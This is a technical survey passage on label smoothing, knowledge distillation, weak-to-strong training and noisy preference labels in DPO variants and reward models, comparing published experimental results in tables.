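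Tests on new tasks are less prone to this problem, though the team still allowed some tuning. The agents' second-best method reached a PGR of 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. According to Wen and colleagues, the method relied heavily on the strong model's own initial predictions, which were much weaker for code.

Wen and colleagues tested EM Posterior on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using data on which chat answers people find helpful. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute this result to the prior, because the model's preferences between the two answers were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked the model only to name A or B in a single token, and they suggest that letting it reason first might work better.

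## Should the weak teacher be trained on smoothed labels?

In the standard weak-to-strong design, only the teacher trains on the trusted labels, so smoothing them affects the student through every weak label the teacher produces. No published experiment seems to have compared a smoothed weak teacher with an unsmoothed one. The closest evidence comes from distillation, where training the teacher on smoothed labels has helped some students and harmed others. In most of those experiments the teacher was at least as large as the student, whereas a weak teacher is smaller.

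### How distillation works

Distillation trains a student on a teacher's predicted probabilities, usually to get a small model that performs almost as well as a large one. A common loss is

L = (1 − β)·H(y, p) + β·H(p_teacher(T), p_student(T))

where y is the original label, β is the weight on the teacher, and T is a temperature that divides both models' logits. A higher temperature gives the wrong classes more influence. Suppose a teacher gives a photograph logits of 8 for "miniature poodle", 5 for "standard poodle" and 0 for "submarine". At T = 1 the probabilities are 95%, 5% and 0.03%. At T = 3 they are 70%, 26% and 5%, so the student gets a much stronger signal that the two poodles look alike.

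Weak-to-strong training on a teacher's probabilities has the same form, with β = 1 and T = 1.

Distillation does more than soften the targets. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that smoothing and distillation brought similar gains on full image datasets, but on smaller subsets the gains were very different and only distillation used the data efficiently. In language-model pretraining, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that distillation helped most on hard-to-predict tokens, while a calculation suggested that smoothing helps most on easy ones.

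Students trained on a teacher's probabilities also learn its mistakes. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), students trained with plain smoothing were at least as accurate as distilled ones, but they didn't share the teacher's errors. This matters more when the teacher is weak and makes many errors.

### The case against smoothing the teacher

In 2019 Müller and colleagues reported that a better teacher could produce a worse student. They trained teachers on MNIST digits and distilled each into a narrower network:

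| Teacher's training | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard targets and dropout | 0.67% | 0.74% |
| Smoothing at α = 0.1, no dropout | 0.59% | 0.91% |

On MNIST's 10,000 test digits, that is 8 fewer mistakes for the teacher and 17 more for the student. Smoothing may not be responsible for the whole difference, because the unsmoothed teacher used dropout and the smoothed one didn't. The student also learned by matching the teacher's logits directly, which Müller and colleagues note is equivalent to using a high temperature.

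Their CIFAR-10 experiment is cleaner. They distilled a ResNet-56 into an AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, using only the teacher's outputs as targets. Smoothing improved the teacher at rates up to 0.6. But students distilled from the smoothed teachers at temperature T = 1 were no better than an AlexNet trained directly on smoothed labels, and sometimes worse. Students of the teacher trained on hard targets beat that baseline at every temperature tried.

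Müller and colleagues argue that smoothing makes a teacher worse for distillation because it produces tight class clusters, which hide how one example differs from another. In *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025) took this effect to an extreme to stop competitors from copying a model. They trained teachers to output nearly the same probabilities for every image in a class. With every distillation method they tried, the students did worse than students trained without a teacher on smoothed labels. This supports the explanation, though ordinary smoothing at 0.1 compresses a teacher's outputs far less.

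### The case for smoothing under label noise

In 2020 Lukasik and colleagues found the opposite when the teacher's own training labels were noisy. They replaced 20% of the labels with random ones, trained a teacher, and distilled it into a student of the same size at T = 2. The table gives the student's accuracy, with α = 0.1 wherever they used smoothing:

| Data and network | No smoothing | Smoothed teacher | Smoothing for the student only | Teacher with forward correction |
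|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 63.98% | 64.48% | 63.83% | 66.65% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 64.31% | 65.63% | 64.50% | 66.35% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 80.44% | 86.95% | 85.72% | 86.81% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 77.98% | 87.10% | 86.98% | 86.88% |

Training the teacher on smoothed labels gained 0.5 to 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.5 to 9.1 on CIFAR-10. In a separate test on CIFAR-100 at T = 1, it helped at every rate up to 0.5. But smoothing only the student's targets worked almost as well on CIFAR-10, and correcting the teacher's loss worked better on CIFAR-100.

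These gains may not carry over to a teacher trained on trusted labels. They came from a teacher that labelled the same images it had trained on, so it passed any wrong labels it had memorised on to the student. Smoothing reduces that memorisation. A weak teacher trains on trusted labels but then labels new examples. In the worked case, only 20 of its 1,000 training labels are wrong, and it never labels those pairs for the student. The noise in weak-to-strong training comes mostly from what the teacher fails to learn.

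### The dispute over temperature

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, challenged the 2019 result on clean labels. They distilled at T = 1 without the original labels. Training a ResNet-50 teacher on smoothed labels raised a ResNet-18 student's accuracy on ImageNet from 71.4% to 71.8%, and a ResNet-50 student's from 76.3% to 77.1%. On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the gains were 1.3 and 1.4 points, but there the teacher itself had improved by 1.6. They agree that smoothing erases information, but argue that it also moves similar classes further apart, which makes them easier for the student to distinguish.

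Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, traced the conflict to temperature. At a high temperature, they argue, a smoothed teacher's probabilities pull the student's representation of each class back towards similar classes, which cancels the extra separation. They therefore recommend using smoothed teachers at T = 1. Each cell below gives the student's accuracy with an unsmoothed ResNet-50 teacher, then with one smoothed at α = 0.1:

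| Student and data | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 71.5%, 71.6% | 71.3%, 68.4% | 69.6%, 66.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.5%, 77.0% | 76.2%, 76.1% | 75.4%, 75.8% |
| ResNet-18, CUB | 80.2%, 80.9% | 80.8%, 80.4% | 80.8%, 78.2% |
| ResNet-50, CUB | 82.9%, 83.7% | 82.5%, 83.4% | 82.1%, 82.1% |
| MobileNetV2, CUB | 81.1%, 81.7% | 81.9%, 80.6% | 81.3%, 79.0% |

At T = 1, the smoothed teacher was better in every row. At higher temperatures it clearly harmed the smaller students, but a ResNet-50 student mostly did as well or better with it. In English-to-German translation, the smoothed teacher was slightly better at all three temperatures, so temperature explains only part of the results.

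A developer can also choose the best temperature for each teacher. Smoothing then changes accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.1 points for the three smaller students, and adds 0.5 and 0.8 points for the two ResNet-50 students. None of these experiments tested a student bigger than its teacher, so they don't show whether the gain would be even larger in that case.

High temperature could explain Müller and colleagues' MNIST result, but not their CIFAR-10 result, where they distilled the smoothed teachers at T = 1. Part of the disagreement between the CIFAR-10 result and the findings of Shen and colleagues may arise because Müller and colleagues let the unsmoothed teacher use higher temperatures, while Shen and colleagues held the temperature at 1 for both teachers.

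More recent work also counts against T = 1 as a general rule. Frank and Davis (2026), in *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation*, fine-tuned their standard teachers with smoothing at 0.1 and varied the temperature from 1 to 40. With long training (512 or 1,024 epochs), students generally improved as T rose to 10 and then levelled off. At T = 10, the teacher's probabilities for the top class and the rest differed by less than 0.01, yet students still learned more from them than from uniformly smoothed labels with the same entropy. Smoothing had therefore not erased all the information about similar classes. Because these teachers were all smoothed, the results don't show whether unsmoothed ones would have done better.

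### Is a less confident teacher better?

Smoothing might also help by making the teacher's probabilities more accurate. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) distilled 17 teachers on CIFAR-100. The teacher's calibration error explained about 90% of the variation in student accuracy, while the teacher's own accuracy explained 56% to 68%. Softening the teachers' outputs with temperature scaling usually improved the students, by up to about two points on CIFAR-100.

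The paper didn't test label smoothing. The closest method in it was mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels and so, like label smoothing, softens the teacher's targets. Students of nine mixup-trained teachers gained 0.4 to 1.7 points, but mixup had also made those teachers more accurate.

Kim and colleagues found that a slightly underconfident teacher could still help, and suggest that its underconfidence balances the hard true labels also used in the student's loss. In standard weak-to-strong training, the student gets no true labels, so nothing would offset the teacher's underconfidence.

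Even imperfect probabilities can be better than hard labels. In a synthetic experiment, *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) found that students could learn more from true probabilities with added noise than from one-hot labels. The best weight for the teacher's probabilities depended on how noisy they were.

### What carries over to a weak teacher

With only two possible answers, there are no similar wrong classes to confuse or separate, so much of the dispute over temperature doesn't apply. The teacher's probability is still useful because it shows how sure the teacher is about each pair. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) describes a two-class theory in which this confidence matters. Over a certain range of noise rates, a student trained on its teacher's soft predictions becomes fully accurate, even though the teacher's error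 rate equals the noise rate.

Smoothing can damage this information. Müller and colleagues measured a loss of information about the gap between two logits, and a two-class teacher's output depends only on that gap. But they measured the loss on the same images used to train the teacher and to distill from it. A weak teacher labels pairs it hasn't seen, where a smoothed network's outputs vary more, so it would probably lose less information, though nobody seems to have measured this.

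If the teacher learns the softened probabilities perfectly, smoothing at α = 0.1 changes its labels as follows:

| Probability without smoothing | With smoothing | Logit gap without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 77% | 1.39 | 1.21 |
| 98% | 93.2% | 3.89 | 2.62 |

The student would become less confident, especially on the clearest pairs. Its best answers wouldn't change, because the average over a group of similar pairs stays on the same side of 50%. The developer could undo the change by subtracting α/2 from each probability and dividing by 1 − α.

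Temperature doesn't have this property if the developer applies it only to the teacher's labels. Suppose the teacher gives answer A probabilities of 99%, 25% and 25% on three pairs that the student can't tell apart. The average is 49.7%, which slightly favours B. At T = 2 the probabilities become 91%, 37% and 37%, and their average is 55%, which favours A.

In this ideal case, smoothing also can't correct a systematic mistake. A weak teacher that can't detect when a shorter answer is better would give the longer one a probability of 77% instead of 80% on every pair, but its labels would still be wrong on the same fifth of the pairs.

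A real teacher won't fit its targets perfectly, so smoothing could either correct its overconfidence or make it underconfident. Theory gives some reason to expect the student to inherit either problem. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a limit on how far the student's calibration error can differ from the teacher's. For two classes, the difference in ECE is at most

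√(1 − exp(−d))

where d is the average KL divergence from the teacher's predictions to the student's. The bound is loose. Even at d = 0.01 it allows a difference of 0.10, twice the largest shift that smoothing at α = 0.1 causes in the ideal case.

In their experiments, which are more informative, they trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models to judge which of two answers was less harmful, using soft labels from smaller teacher models in the same families. As the students trained for more epochs, their accuracy and calibration error both moved towards the teacher's. The largest GPT-2 student became less accurate than its teacher, which scored 90.95%. Long training on weak labels therefore makes the teacher's calibration more important, but these experiments didn't vary smoothing.

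Given this evidence, training on hard trusted labels and then applying temperature scaling seems a better default than label smoothing for a weak teacher too, especially if a filter will rank the teacher's labels by confidence.

To test smoothing, a developer should train the teacher with and without it, then compare the resulting students' accuracy rather than their PGR. Suppose smoothing raises the teacher's accuracy from 80% to 81% and the student's from 86% to 86.3%, with a ceiling of 92%. The student is better, but PGR falls from 0.50 to 0.48 because the teacher improved more.

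## Does smoothing help with language models and preference labels?

In language models, smoothing at the usual rate has made confidence on multiple-choice questions much more accurate, with almost no effect on how many answers are right. Results are less consistent for preference labels, which mark the better of two answers. Smoothing has helped when these labels were very noisy, but on data of ordinary quality, one common training method has usually done slightly better with hard labels.

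### Smoothing during instruction tuning

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens (words or pieces of words). In instruction tuning, developers train it to predict each token of example responses to requests. They usually treat the responses as correct, so smoothing them is closer to smoothing trusted labels than the experiments with noisy images were. The match isn't exact, because a sentence can often continue in several good ways and the response shows only one.

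In a language model, each token in the vocabulary is a class. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, α = 0.1 leaves 90% of the probability on the given token and gives every other token about four ten-millionths. The logit gap between the given token and any other stops growing at 14.65, compared with 2.94 for two classes.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction tuning made several open-weight models overconfident on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. They then tuned three models on three instruction datasets, with hard targets and with α = 0.1. The table gives the ECE on MMLU, first with hard targets and then with smoothing:

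| Model | Alpaca | Tulu3Mixture | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.134, 0.094 | 0.096, 0.028 | 0.071, 0.014 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.113, 0.073 | 0.050, 0.012 | 0.038, 0.016 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.343, 0.125 | 0.341, 0.020 | 0.353, 0.016 |

Smoothing also lowered the ECE on two other benchmarks in every case, and accuracy never changed by more than 1.1 points. For HellaSwag, one of the two, the paper gives identical figures for two different models tuned on Alpaca, which is probably a copying error. The reductions in ECE are large, but temperature scaling might achieve much the same, as it did for image models. The results cover only calibration, so they don't show whether smoothing makes it harder to tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones.

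Smoothing can take a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large. Efficient code for hard targets avoids storing the full table of logits, but smoothing also needs the sum of all the logits at each position, which that code doesn't compute. For 8,192 tokens and Gemma2-2B's vocabulary, a standard implementation used 28,000 MB of memory for the smoothed loss and its gradients. Huang and colleagues wrote a version that uses 1,164 MB and takes about as long as the version with hard targets.

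### Large vocabularies and small hidden sizes

When Huang and colleagues tuned LLaMA3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same data, smoothing clearly helped the largest but did much less for the other two. They suggest this is because a small model with a large vocabulary can't become very confident in the first place.

The argument starts from the last layer, which multiplies a vector of D numbers (D is the hidden size) by a matrix to get one logit per token. If no number in the vector is larger than σ_h and the matrix stretches vectors by at most σ_C, the vector of logits has a length of at most ρ√D, where ρ = σ_C·σ_h. This limits how far one logit can rise above the others. With V tokens the largest possible gap is

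g = ρ·√(DV / (V − 1))

which is almost exactly ρ√D. The top token's probability therefore can't exceed 1 / (1 + (V − 1)·e^(−g)), and the entropy of the prediction can't fall below a corresponding minimum. A larger vocabulary lowers the ceiling on confidence and a larger hidden size raises it. For example, if ρ were 0.3 (a value chosen only for illustration), the ceilings would be:

| Hidden size | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
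|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 96% | 86% | 75% |
| 4,096 | 99.99% | 99.94% | 99.88% |

Smoothing penalises excess confidence, so it has little to correct in a model with a low ceiling, and it can't fix underconfidence.

The bound is correct, but it may not explain the results. It depends on ρ, which differs between trained models, and it limits confidence over the whole vocabulary, while MMLU compares only four options. The bound also doesn't easily explain Gemma2-2B. That model has a vocabulary of 256,000 and a hidden size of only 2,304, yet it was the most overconfident of the three models in the main experiment and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to its softcapping, which limits the size of the logits, and argue that softcapping lets small models become overconfident. This explanation seems doubtful, because shrinking the logits should make high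 confidence harder to reach. Anyone tuning a small model would do better to measure its calibration than to rely on the bound.

### Languages outside the tuning data

Smoothing can also affect inputs quite unlike the smoothed examples. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* used similar models and two of the same tuning datasets, then tested the models on GlobalMMLU, which has the same questions in 42 languages. Many of these languages were absent from the tuning data. The average ECE was:

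| Model and tuning data | Before tuning | Hard targets | Smoothing, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, OpenHermes | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Gemma2-2B, Tulu3Mixture | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B, OpenHermes | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B, Tulu3Mixture | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenHermes | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu3Mixture | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

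In Yoruba, which wasn't in the tuning data, tuning with hard targets raised confidence without raising accuracy, and smoothing removed much of the excess.

The results were weaker on MMLU-ProX, a harder test in 29 languages with up to ten options per question. Smoothing cut Gemma2-2B's ECE from 0.171 to 0.087 after tuning on OpenHermes, but it cut Llama-3.1-8B's only from 0.159 to 0.153. Instruction tuning doesn't always worsen calibration. Mistral-7B's ECE on this test fell from 0.150 before tuning to about 0.13 after it, even with hard targets.

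Smoothing some examples lowered confidence on very different ones, which is encouraging for a small trusted set. But in these experiments, no weak labels were pushing confidence back up, as they would in a mixed dataset.

### How DPO uses preference labels

Developers can use preference labels to train a reward model, then train a language model to earn high scores from it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference labels. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert calls the May 2023 DPO paper a breakthrough in making this kind of research accessible.

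DPO assumes that the aim is a high reward r without moving too far from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before preference training. With β as the price of moving away, the best model π gives each answer a a probability proportional to π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β). Rearranging gives

r(a) = β ln(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + constant

where the constant is the same for every answer to the same prompt. It cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from the other's, which leaves a scaled margin between the chosen answer and the rejected one:

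m = β·[ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

DPO models the probability that the chosen answer is better as σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, and its loss is −ln σ(m). The margin has the same role as the logit gap in a two-class classifier. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as m grows, so training can push the rejected answer's probability towards zero no matter how large β is.

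### Conservative DPO

In 2023 Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO, which smooths the preference label. If ε is the assumed probability that a label points the wrong way, the loss is

−(1 − ε) ln σ(m) − ε ln σ(−m)

The slope with respect to m is σ(m) − (1 − ε), which is zero at

m = ln((1 − ε) / ε)

With a flip rate of ε = 0.1, the best margin is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 instead of infinity. Since ε equals α/2, this is smoothing at α = 0.2. The usual α = 0.1 gives a best margin of 2.94, as before.

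A margin of 2.2 still allows a large change. At β = 0.1, it means the model has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If each answer is 100 tokens long, this could mean that every token in the chosen answer became about 12% more likely and every token in the rejected answer about 10% less likely.

Setting the flip rate to the real noise rate suits a model that fits each label separately. If the model instead averages over many similar pairs, the noise has already softened the average label. Conservative DPO then softens it again, to 0.82, which lowers the best margin to about 1.5.

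### Robust DPO

Robust DPO does the reverse and removes the effect of the noise. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed the loss

(−(1 − ε) ln σ(m) + ε ln σ(−m)) / (1 − 2ε)

For ε = 0.1, the observed label gets a weight of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 and the reversed label gets −0.1/0.8 = −0.125. These are the same weights as negative smoothing at α = −0.25, so this is loss correction for preference labels.

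The difference shows in how hard each method pushes the margin up at ε = 0.1:

| Model's probability for the labelled answer | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.135 |

Like other forms of negative smoothing, robust DPO never stops pushing the model toward the labeled preference on any single pair. The strength of this push never falls below 0.125, even when the label is wrong.

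Chowdhury and colleagues prove that robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO needs with clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 10%, that is 1.6 times as much. Their proof covers a simplified class of models and assumes random errors at a known rate. The bounds of Zhu and colleagues give the same factor for two-class labels.

### Experiments comparing the three

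Chowdhury and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews positively. They took 10,000 pairs of continuations, flipped 40% of the labels at random, and scored the results with a sentiment classifier that they treated as the truth. A second test used Anthropic's dialogue preferences, whose noise rate is unknown, with ε = 0.1. The dialogue figures are the percentage improvement in win rate over the model before preference training:

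| Method | Film reviews, mean reward | Dialogue, GPT-2 Large | Dialogue, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

Robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean film-review labels. Conservative DPO did worse than making no adjustment. If it used the true flip rate of 0.4, its average target for the better answer was 0.52, which left very little signal to learn from.

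Two details make the comparison less decisive. Ordinary DPO's film-review scores fluctuated a good deal during training, and at step 400 conservative DPO was ahead, 0.82 to 0.72. For the dialogue test, the team chose ε = 0.1 because robust DPO did best with it, then used the same value for conservative DPO, which might have done better with another.

A more recent comparison had a similar result for smoothing. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, trained three models on UltraFeedback, a set of AI-generated preferences, without adding noise. Across seven test sets per model, conservative DPO lost to ordinary DPO in 18 of 21 comparisons, with an average win rate of about 46%. Training lasted only one epoch, which left the models little time to memorise wrong labels, so smoothing may mostly have slowed useful learning. A reward model judged the answers, and each result comes from a single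 run. The same table includes a method called rDPO, but its figures may not describe robust DPO, because the paper's list of baselines cites a different source for the method.

### When one flip rate isn't enough

Both conservative and robust DPO assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *RE-PO* points out that errors in real preference data come from careless annotators, unclear instructions, different levels of expertise and sometimes deliberate sabotage. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) shows that when the error rate depends on the input, wrong labels dominate the gradient of an ordinary reward-model loss where errors are likely, and the model learns them. As with any classifier, smoothing can't correct this where most of the labels are wrong.

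Cho and colleagues instead treat each label as possibly right, reversed or a tie. Their method, PLC-DPO, compares the student's margin on a pair with its recent average. A high margin is evidence that the label is right, a very low margin is evidence that it is reversed, and a margin near the average suggests a tie. The loss then reinforces the label, reverses it or pulls the margin towards zero, in proportion to this evidence. PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO in the 21 comparisons was about 59%.

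Tests on the smallest model suggest that most of this gain came from reversing some labels rather than softening them. The full method averaged 59.0% on four of the test sets. Removing the tie option, which softens the target, lowered the average to 57.6%, while removing the option to reverse labels lowered it to 51.6%.

Like adaptive smoothing, this could work against trusted labels that contradict a mistake the model has learned, and PLC-DPO might even reverse them. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can be misleading when the model and its reference model share systematic errors.

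Other methods avoid using one flip rate for all pairs. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a weight for each pair. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the language model to match a reward model's scores, which gives each pair its own finite margin. The latter method did about as well as DPO on unbiased preferences and significantly better on biased ones.

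### Smoothing in reward models

Smoothing looks better when the developer trains a separate reward model. In their film-review test, Chowdhury and colleagues also trained reward models on the labels with 40% flipped, then used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the language model against them. The mean reward was 0.78 with an ordinary reward model, 0.87 with a smoothed one and 0.94 with the robust loss. In DPO on the same task, smoothing had lowered the final score. One possible reason for the difference, which the experiment didn't test, is that PPO pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates, and a less extreme reward model is harder to exploit.

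*GRAM* (2025) reports that label smoothing is critical for its reward model, a language model that generates a label token to name the better answer. The smoothing covers only the possible label tokens, which avoids the problem of a huge vocabulary. The paper also notes that smoothing had previously done little for language models and sometimes made them worse.

### Mixing trusted and weak preference labels

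The study closest to the worked case, *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026), smooths the weak labels. It used 500 labelled pairs of answers to train a probe, a simple linear classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. The probe then labelled about 50,000 more pairs for preference training.

These weak labels were very noisy. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the probe for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, agreed with the original labels only 57.7% of the time, though human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time. The table compares that model, trained with DPO on the probe's labels, with one trained on all 50,000 original labels:

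| Smoothing setting | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0% | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 18.4% | 57.2% | 24.4% |
| 0.25 | 25.4% | 40.0% | 34.6% |
| 0.4 | 24.6% | 32.8% | 42.6% |

If the setting is a flip rate, as in conservative DPO, 0.4 is close to the actual rate of disagreement and stops the margin at about 0.4. Heavy smoothing nearly halved the number of comparisons the model lost. Much of that drop was matched by a rise in ties, which suggests that smoothing helped partly by keeping the model from changing much. But the share of wins among comparisons that weren't ties also rose, from 21% to 43%. The result comes from one small model that tended to produce broken text after DPO on the probe's labels, so larger models may gain less.

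The same study tested IPO, which aims for a fixed finite margin on every pair. With Qwen 3 14B, the model trained on probe labels won or tied 86% of comparisons with its original-label counterpart under IPO, but only 34% under DPO. This fits the idea that unlimited margins make DPO fragile. But the counterpart was a different model for each method, so IPO's higher rate may also be due to IPO being worse at using the original labels.

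Weak labels were useful only when correct ones were scarce. With DPO, Galatolo and Beloucif found that 500 correct labels plus the probe's labels worked as well as somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 correct labels used directly.

*CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a music study, likewise smoothed only the weak labels. It first trained a reward model on machine-generated labels and then fine-tuned it on real ones. Smoothing the machine-generated labels raised accuracy from 75.2% to 77.8% for judging musical quality, and from 71.0% to 74.0% for judging how well the music matched its instructions. Without smoothing, the loss on real data rose sharply during the first stage while accuracy changed much less, a sign of overconfidence. The team also limited that stage to 1.5 epochs, which may have contributed to the gain.

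*RRPO* (2025), by contrast, smooths the trusted labels for a reward model that judges emotion in speech. These are a small, high-quality set of human labels used to fine-tune the model after initial training. The reason given is that emotions are often ambiguous, so even a careful label shouldn't be absolute. The fine-tuning also adds two other regularisers, so an improvement from all three together doesn't show that smoothing trusted labels works.

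For DPO on a mixture, the formula for the best margin gives a reason not to smooth only the trusted labels. If the student can fit every pair individually, smoothing the trusted labels at α = 0.1 stops their margins at 2.94, while the margins on hard weak labels keep growing, so the least reliable labels change the model most. Matching each group's flip rate to its noise rate would instead stop the trusted margins at ln 49 ≈ 3.89 and the weak ones at ln 4 ≈ 1.39. This argument is a derivation, and matching the rates would not protect against systematic errors.

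Another possibility is to use the trusted labels to correct the weak ones. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) did this for image generators, with 100 to 1,250 human-labelled pairs out of 5,000 and synthetic labels for the rest. Its method scored higher than ordinary DPO at every number of human labels tested, and its advantage grew as that number rose.

Debiased losses commonly add the average loss on weak labels over all the data to the average difference between the trusted and weak losses on the trusted pairs. In the worked case with random errors, this would give the better answer an average target of 0.80 + (0.98 − 0.80) = 0.98. Smoothing the trusted labels at α = 0.1 would lower that target to 0.932 for the whole dataset, whereas in a simple mixture it lowers the average only from 0.818 to 0.813. A developer who uses such a loss should therefore choose α as carefully as if they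 were smoothing all 10,000 labels.
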